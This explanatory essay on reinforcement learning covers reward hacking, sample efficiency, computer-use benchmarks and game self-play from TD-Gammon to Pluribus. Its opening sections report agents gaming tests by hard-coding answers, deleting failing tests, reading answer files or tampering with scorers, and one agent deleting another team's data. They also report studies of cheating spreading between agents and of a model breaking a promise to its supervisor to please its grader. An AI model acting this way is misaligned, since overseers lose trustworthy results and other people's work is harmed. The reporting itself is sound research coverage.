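Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In the first section's example, a system tries to fix a program with a bug and earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. It could repair the bug, but it could also add a line that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or delete the tests that fail. All three earn the same reward, so training makes all three more likely.

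Reward hacking can make a system look far more skilled than it is. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Instructions not to cheat helped, and the strictest version lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more often when given the instructions.

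In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with software tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan counted it as cheating if an agent tampered with the scorer or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

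The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
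| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

The small differences near the top mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's. The much larger gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, at least in situations like these.

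Cheating rates also depend on what agents are told and see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

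Counting how often AI agents cheat also requires scoring each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its test records, and treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such a judge by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

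### Learning to please the grader

A worse possibility is that a system learns a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this habit because, as long as the grader rewards the right thing, the system behaves just like one that has learned to do what its developers want.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), they trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can finish the task only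 by using it.

The team used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 2 times as high early in training, and about 68 times as high late in training, when the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty.

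Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of taste, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They retrained 36 models for each of four stages of the run, one for every combination of three matters of taste, six pairs and two directions. On 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between the other three authorities changed little.

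The study has weak points. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the team checked its method on a model it had trained to please users, the method wrongly pointed to the grader on three of the four tests, perhaps because that training hadn't worked well. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the habit.

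Why would such a habit spread? Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for questions like this. It is called Trait Selection Decomposition, and it measures which pressures in training make a trait more common. The simplest case follows from the adjustment rule in the first section. If a policy only chooses whether or not to show some trait, the pressure towards the trait is

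pressure = p · (1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the trait, R₁ is their average reward, and R₀ is the average reward of the other attempts. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.25 on average. If 1% of attempts cheat, the pressure is about 0.007. If 50% cheat, it is about 0.19, or 25 times as strong. A rare trick can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then quickly become common.

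Developers vary training tasks so that skills carry over to new ones, but this variety may also teach a system to please its grader. Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. If a system practises in a hundred environments, a trick that works in only one is rewarded in a hundredth of the practice, but working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same prediction.

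## Counting the attempts a machine can make

Andrej Karpathy describes tasks that a machine can practise as resettable, efficient (meaning that many attempts are practical) and rewardable. Wei's verifier's law is mostly about rewards, but a task can also fail on the other two conditions. Nobody can rerun a penalty shoot-out in a World Cup final, so it isn't resettable, even though the score is clear. A crop trial can be restarted, but only once a year, which makes many attempts impractical.

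Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that for AI to progress quickly in a field, the field has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. This means a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. In programming, for example, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature. If one agent succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what they did, so training can reinforce what the successful agent did.

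Patel's main example is computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Success is often easy to check. In online shopping, for example, the right item either arrives or doesn't. Yet he finds that AI has improved more slowly here than in mathematics and programming. A thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Patel also mentions two other causes: models see much less good visual material than text in their early training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, the units of data that language models process. Slow progress therefore wouldn't by itself prove that a shortage of replayable attempts was the cause.

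### Computer use in 2026

Progress on short tasks has been fast. OSWorld tests computer use, and its original tasks take a person about two minutes each. On a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, GPT-5.2 succeeded 47.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 75.0%, compared with 72.4% for people, according to OpenAI figures that the news site DevStyler reported. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent 90.2%.

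Agents do less well on longer tasks. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The benchmark scores about 27 checkpoints per task. In June the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, passed an average of 54.8% of the checkpoints but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

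By late November the highest partial score on Steel.dev's list was 77.9%, from Claude Fable 5.1, which completed 41.7% of tasks, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the best completion rate among the other results, 32.0%, and a partial score of 66.9%, so it passed only about half of the checkpoints on the tasks it didn't finish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts the completion rate, which is more useful to anyone who needs the whole claim filed. Speed is less of a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, though on a subset of tasks that work offline and with simulated waiting times.

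Patel's claim should therefore be narrowed to say that AI has passed the human baseline on short computer tasks but is still unreliable on long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents lose track of constraints, miss messages that arrive midway, guess when they should ask, and spend under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. These failures have little to do with clicking and typing. Long tasks in a changing environment are also the hardest to copy and replay, so the results fit Patel's explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that long tasks offer more chances to go wrong.

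### Practice totals

In games, machines have had as many attempts as their developers could pay for. Nobody records every practice game a professional plays, so the human figures below are deliberately generous estimates. They assume ten games of Go or chess a day for 30 years, and twelve hours a day of the team video game Dota 2 for ten years. The machine figures come from DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), its 2018 paper on AlphaZero, and OpenAI's 2019 account of OpenAI Five's victory over the Dota 2 world champions. The three systems they describe all learned by playing against themselves.

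| Learner | Practice | Time it took | Multiple of the human estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go or chess professional | 110,000 games | 30 years | 1 | Estimate |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller version | 4.9 million games | 3 days | 45 | DeepMind, 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version | 29 million games | 40 days | 260 | DeepMind, 2017 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | 400 | DeepMind, 2018 |
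| Dota 2 professional | 5 years of play | 10 years | 1 | Estimate |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of play | 10 months | 9,000 | OpenAI, 2019 |

AlphaZero played nearly 1,400 games of chess a second, because thousands of processors were playing at once. If it had played one game at a time, at an hour each, it would have needed about 5,000 years to play the same number.

### The sample-efficiency gap

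In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates that people are close to a million times more sample-efficient than language models. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, so a factor of a million is near the top of the range his figures imply.

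The comparison leaves out everything that children see and touch. Patel accepts that including it could raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. But he argues that most of this input can't explain why people learn quickly, because people who can't see or hear are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution did the training in advance, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied good rules for learning.

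Another possible explanation is that brains are bigger. By Patel's rough count, a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a leading model about 5 trillion parameters. Larger networks do need less data, and a formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study of language models gives an idea of how much less:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If developers split a fixed computing budget optimally between N and D, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the parameter term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the error, so developers could divide D by 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far too small to close the gap, though nobody has checked the formula anywhere near a network of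 infinite size.

Prior knowledge explains more of the gap. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple game so that, for example, a ladder no longer looked like something to climb. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty with the disguises. A network trained from scratch faces something like the disguised game every time. Patel's best reply is that the gap persists after a model's general training. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

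Trained models can learn very quickly within a single session. OpenAI reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Astra scored 99.9% overall in that test, which used OpenAI's own setup. It scored 62.7% under the neutral setup, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), so part of its performance depends on the software around the model.

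Developers can afford this inefficiency in language models because they pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* goes further and argues that a shortage of data would slow each stage of AI progress without stopping its acceleration.

### Practice in imagination

EfficientZero, a game-playing system from 2021, seems to have closed the gap only if its simulated attempts are left out of the count. Patel writes that after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had also had two hours. It makes about 100,000 decisions in that time. As it plays, it builds a model that predicts where each move will lead and what reward will follow. Before each real move, it uses the model to try dozens of continuations, and it then trains on the choices that turned out best.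 At 50 continuations per move, it simulates five million continuations during two hours of real play.

So EfficientZero needs fewer real attempts because it does more computing. Whether that counts as human-like efficiency depends on how much people rehearse in their heads, which nobody can measure well. In practice, the tradeoff is excellent wherever real attempts are scarce and computing isn't. But its successor, EfficientZero V2, still did badly at some games where rewards are rare and finding them takes long exploration.

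### When success is rare

Rare success is a problem for all reinforcement learning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001 and k = 64, the chance of at least one success in a batch is 1 − 0.999^64, or 6.2%. About 94 batches in 100 therefore contain only failures, and the policy learns nothing from them. With a thousand attempts the chance rises to 63%, and with three thousand to 95%.

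Raising p is often cheaper. At p = 0.01, the same 64 attempts include at least one success 47% of the time. This is a large part of why developers buy worked examples from experts before reinforcement learning starts. Even then, Patel says, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

Long tasks lower p again. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and can't recover from a mistake, will complete a 300-step task only 4.9% of the time. Patel once used tax returns to make this point, and Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that almost any such job breaks down into smaller parts that are easy to check. The arithmetic supports him, because if the 300 steps split into ten parts of 30, the same agent gets each part right 74% of the time, which gives training plenty of successes to learn from.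 But the parts depend on each other, and *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents were weakest at keeping track of such dependencies.

Doing taxes remains a good test of who is right. Two Anthropic researchers told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 an AI should be able to gather receipts, email people for invoices and file a return. Patel gave even odds of that happening by 2028. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it showed the model filling in a Form 1040, the main US income tax form, but filling in the form is only the last part of the job.

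### Companies, elections and court cases

Patel asks how anyone would train an AI to build a business, win a court case or help a candidate win an election. All three have a score of sorts, but an AI would get few attempts at them.

Suppose a start-up takes five years to prove itself, and an untrained system succeeds once in a thousand tries. A batch of 64 attempts would need 64 sets of investors, staff and customers, and after five years there would still be a 94% chance that none had succeeded, leaving the developers no success to reinforce. Even a success would be hard to learn from. Lyndon Johnson won the 1948 Democratic nomination for the Senate in Texas by 87 votes, a margin so small that almost any decision in the campaign could have produced it. Nobody can rerun the last week of that campaign with a different speech to see what changes, as a chess program can go back to move 20 and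 try another move.

The world also changes between attempts, sometimes because of them. A successful company takes customers the next one would have needed, and a winning legal argument can become a precedent that both sides cite in the next case. Having many records of past cases helps less than one might expect, because none shows how the same case would have ended under a different strategy.

People face these limits too. A founder may start three companies in a lifetime, and a trial lawyer who has argued two hundred cases has seen at most two hundred verdicts. Machines lose their usual advantage in such work, and whichever side learns more from very little evidence will do better. Parts of the work still allow plenty of practice, such as finding precedents or questioning a witness in a mock trial, and a system could become very good at those without any practice at winning real cases.

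### Copies of real software

When computer-use agents can't practise on a real website or program, the obvious remedy is to build a copy. *OSWorld 2.0* shows that this works, at least for testing. Its team hosts 31 copies of services such as email, banking and team chat, which never block an agent or change their layout without warning. Creating the tasks still takes a lot of human labour. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, from the design to the scoring program. When the team asked a language model to propose tasks, the results had unrealistic documents, shallow workflows and loopholes in the scoring.

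Patel expects AI to build faithful copies itself once it programs well enough, and computer use to improve quickly after that. For now, developers also turn to people who know the software. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership, the first of a small number, that turns the work of a contract-software firm into training tasks. Progress therefore depends partly on which trades developers pick. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on a talk he gave in 2026, reports him as saying that models excel at whatever went into their reinforcement learning and struggle outside it.

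A simulated copy of a job can also leave out the difficult part. Office workers mostly get their tasks in ordinary words. In a simulated calendar system built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 40% of the time when the task described each calendar that way, and about 90% when it gave the calendar's identifier, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

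### Learning from deployment

Millions of people already give AI systems real work every day. Patel estimates that serving these users takes 30 to 50% of a leading developer's computing, yet the models learn almost nothing from the work. The one working exception he gives is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type and learns from whether they accept them. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and every request trains the same narrow skill. A model that had to learn how one particular company works would have far less data to learn from.

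Patel's preferred method for that is on-policy self-distillation. After a model has worked somewhere for a week, it can consult the whole week's record, which improves its predictions. Developers then train a copy, without the record, to match the experienced model's predictions. The copy gets feedback on every word it writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score at the end, and developers don't need an automatic check for the week's work. But the copy will also learn the experienced model's mistakes. Patel imagines this in use by the end of 2027 but gives no example of a product that does it for individual users.

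Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees fewer obstacles in principle. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he considers these differences a matter of degree, and both are shrinking.

### Learned simulators

EfficientZero's method might also extend beyond games with simple screens. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to predict the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside its own predictions, without playing the real game. It managed to mine diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps. Patel imagines language models doing the same for office work, by writing practice versions of the jobs they encounter and rehearsing in them. He calls this "dreaming"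 and says it is much more speculative than the other remedies.

A system that practises in a simulator learns the simulator's errors too. Minecraft is easier to simulate accurately than an election because it obeys fixed rules, and thousands of hours of video show them at work. A simulated election would have to predict how voters respond to a campaign that no one has tried, which is what the candidate wants to find out.

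## Games: practice by playing against oneself

A program can practice a board game without a learned simulator, because the rules determine what follows from every move. It also doesn't need a human opponent, because it can play against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Self-play has led to moves that no expert had thought of, and to programs that beat every person and every earlier program.

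### TD-Gammon and the gap between two guesses

Backgammon is a race between two sets of checkers in which dice decide how far a player may move. A player can also hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation because there are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every turn has several hundred continuations, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A good program therefore has to judge positions well without calculating far.

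*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes two ways of teaching a neural network to play backgammon. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. Its network estimates how the game will end from a given position, and the program picks the move that leads to the best estimate.

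The estimates also provide the feedback. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later a 45% chance. The second guess is usually the better one, since it comes closer to the end of the game, so the training program moves the first guess slightly towards it:

Δw = α · (Y₂ − Y₁) · ∇Y₁

Here w stands for the network's parameters, α is a small step size, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two guesses. The last term is the direction of parameter change that raises the first guess fastest. In the example Y₂ − Y₁ is −0.15, so the update lowers the first guess a little. Sometimes the difference is only bad luck with the dice, but luck averages out over many games.

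The full method also passes part of each correction back to earlier positions. With a decay factor of 0.5, the position one move earlier gets half the correction and the one before that gets a quarter. After the last move, the real result replaces the second guess. This result is the only information from outside the network, and over thousands of games it spreads back towards the opening. A game of 50 to 60 moves gives the network 50 to 60 corrections to learn from, instead of a single score at the end.

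TD-Gammon started with random parameters, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the positions of the checkers played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Tesauro then added the features he had designed for Neurogammon using expert knowledge, and this stronger version competed against the best human players.

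In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost 7 points over 38 games, and the next lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These results put TD-Gammon close to the best people but not ahead of them, though luck plays a large part in 40 games of backgammon. Some experts who studied its moves rated it higher than its results suggested. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, thought its positional judgement was far better than his own and that he had an advantage only in small technical areas.

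People copied TD-Gammon, which is the clearest evidence that it had gone beyond its predecessors. For 30 years, nearly every expert had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move known as slotting, so a network trained to imitate the experts of the 1980s would have learned to slot. TD-Gammon rated separating its two rearmost checkers more highly, and that move came out ahead when the program played out both positions many times with different dice. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

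Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped the program succeed. Dice force a program into positions it wouldn't have chosen, and they help ensure that even randomly played games end. In a game without dice, he warned, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Programs learning chess or Go would need some other source of variety.

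### AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

In the first versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, one network learned to imitate experts by predicting their moves, then improved through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

For AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, left out the human games and started with the rules and a random network. The network takes in a position and returns two things. One is p, a probability for each possible move. The other is v, a forecast of the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

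1. *Search.* Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows promising moves through a tree of continuations until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the value to the average of every move on the way there.
2. *Play.* The program chooses a move according to how many simulations went through it, and then does the same for the other side.
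3. *Score.* At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. *Adjustment.* The training program changes the parameters so that p comes closer to the search's preferences and v comes closer to z.

At each point in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

U = c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found for the move, P is the probability that the network gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. ΣN is the total for all moves from that position, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose 100 simulations have gone through three moves, and c is 1:

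| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.185 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.165 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.207 |

The next simulation tries C because five visits are too few to judge it, even though C has the lowest average and the network gave it a low probability. If the new position is worth 0.40, C's average rises to 0.10 and the search tries C again. If the position is worth −0.20, C's average falls to zero and the search goes back to A.

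Suppose that after all 1,600 simulations, 25% have gone through A, 10% through B and 65% through C. The search has overruled the network, which had preferred A. The training program then reduces a measure of error called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

Here π is each move's share of the visits, and Σ sums the terms over all moves. If the network forecast 0.1 and the player won, the first term is 0.9², or 0.81. The second term is 1.74 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.86 if they matched the search exactly. The third term is a small penalty on large parameters, which keeps the network from memorising particular games.

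This loop explains how practice can produce play better than any example. Searching with a mediocre network finds better moves than the network would choose without searching. Once the network has learned to suggest those moves, the same amount of search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves again. The results of finished games correct the network's forecasts of who will win.

Even after training, search raised the final network's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Without search, it was rated slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144.

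Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness during training in two ways. It adds random noise to the network's move probabilities before each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, so it doesn't always play the most-visited move.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After three days, it had rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use and favored some that were new to them. But it was late in learning to play ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about Go. A machine therefore doesn't have to learn the parts of a skill in order of how difficult people find them.

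### AlphaZero in three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or mirrored. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed this aid in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and applied the method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their program, AlphaZero, used a separate network for each game but kept almost all the settings the same. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, though with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

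| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Lee Sedol | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals, online | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | AlphaGo (2016) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
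| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo, a champion program | 90 | 2 | 8 |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero played none of their matches against people. The claim that they are superhuman rests on indirect comparisons. For example, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its games against professionals. The Go results are so one-sided that the conclusion is safe. In chess, programs had been stronger than people for years, so the match with Stockfish shows how AlphaZero compared with other machines. AlphaZero scored 64%, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, but both sides had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions.

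AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero made up for this by using its network to pick out the few continuations worth examining. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

### Deep Blue won without practice

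In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5, with almost no help from machine practice. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the computer's 480 chess chips searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. To judge a position, Deep Blue added up values for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on a file without pawns. People had designed most of these features and set their values by hand. Grandmasters had also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

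An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in February 1996. Before the 1997 rematch, its developers did most of the learning. They studied where the machine had gone wrong, played test games with grandmaster Joel Benjamin and added more than 1,500 features. Automatic tools helped tune a few of the features' values.

Deep Blue shows that a machine can beat the best person at a skill without practising it, if fast calculation makes up for weaker judgement and experts can write down enough of what they know. But such work is hard to reuse. A shogi version would have needed new chips and new experts, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules of shogi and another training run. Deep Blue also won its six-game match by only one point, which is weak evidence that it was the better player. Chess programs took a clear lead in the following years.

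### The limits of imitation

To test how far imitation would have taken the same network, AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a copy to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. The copy correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of self-play and 51.3% for the larger version after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the copy within a day of starting self-play.

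An imitator scores well on the prediction test by matching the professionals' moves, including their mistakes. When a professional misses the best move, a network that finds it loses a point. The comparison is slightly unfair to imitation, since the imitator was trained on amateurs' games and might have played better if it had learned from stronger players. But even a perfect copy of a professional would play only as well as that professional.

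Starting from human games does not impose the same limit. AlphaGo Master began by imitating human games, continued with self-play and then won 60 games in a row against professionals. It later lost to AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. But Master also relied on hand-made features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the match doesn't show how much of the difference came from the human games.

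Even a network that only imitates experts can surpass them if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose 11 experts each choose the better of two moves 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A network that learns which move most of them choose, and always plays it, will be right 92% of the time. But this works only for mistakes that the experts don't share. Almost all backgammon experts chose slotting, so a network that followed the majority would have slotted every time.

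A different argument appears in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of AI. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars without knowing the laws behind them. A system trained to predict his next entry would do best if it worked out those laws, and would then understand the planets better than Brahe did.

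This is possible in principle, because Brahe's records contain information about Mars as well as about Brahe. In practice, the essay acknowledges, language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics when researchers studied them. The essay also cites AlphaGo as a system that surpassed the people it learned from. But AlphaGo practised against itself as well, so its success doesn't show what imitation alone can achieve.

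### Hidden cards and regret

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a good move stays good no matter how often a player makes it. In poker, the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it, as Facebook explained when it presented the poker program Pluribus. If a player bets heavily only with the best possible hand, the others will learn to fold, and the hand will win very little.

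The usual kind of search is unreliable in games with hidden information, such as poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, use rock-paper-scissors to show why. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as anything else, so a program that looks one move ahead may settle on rock. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every round.

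The remedy is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing at random, with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Poker programs approximate such strategies through regret minimisation. Suppose a program plays rock against paper and scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors +1, so its regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. The program adds these numbers to running totals. In a common version, it then plays each option in proportion to that option's total, which here means paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Its opponent, a copy that learns in the same way, will start to play rock more often, and each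 keeps adjusting to the other. Their strategies may be lopsided at any moment, but the averages over all rounds approach one third for each option.

Pluribus learned six-player Texas hold'em by playing against itself. After each simulated hand, it went back over one player's decisions and worked out how much better or worse the other actions would have done. To keep the calculation manageable, it treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Computing this basic strategy took eight days on one server and cost about $144. During real games, Pluribus searched for a better strategy. It worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting on the hand it had, so that its bets revealed little about its cards.

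Thirteen professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker took turns playing against the program Pluribus, five at a time. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, after a statistical correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so a break-even player would be unlikely, but not extremely unlikely, to do this well. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5. The experiments support the claim that Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, but they were too short to show that it was better than each of them.

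Professional poker players regard it as a mistake to open a betting round after calling at the end of the previous one, but Pluribus did this much more often than they do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives a similar example from Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017 using unusually large bets that weren't part of top-level play at the time.

### Many players and real time

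With more than two players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a game in which everyone picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one, the chosen spots won't be evenly spaced. Pluribus therefore had no guarantee of success at a six-player table, and the evidence that it plays well comes from its results.

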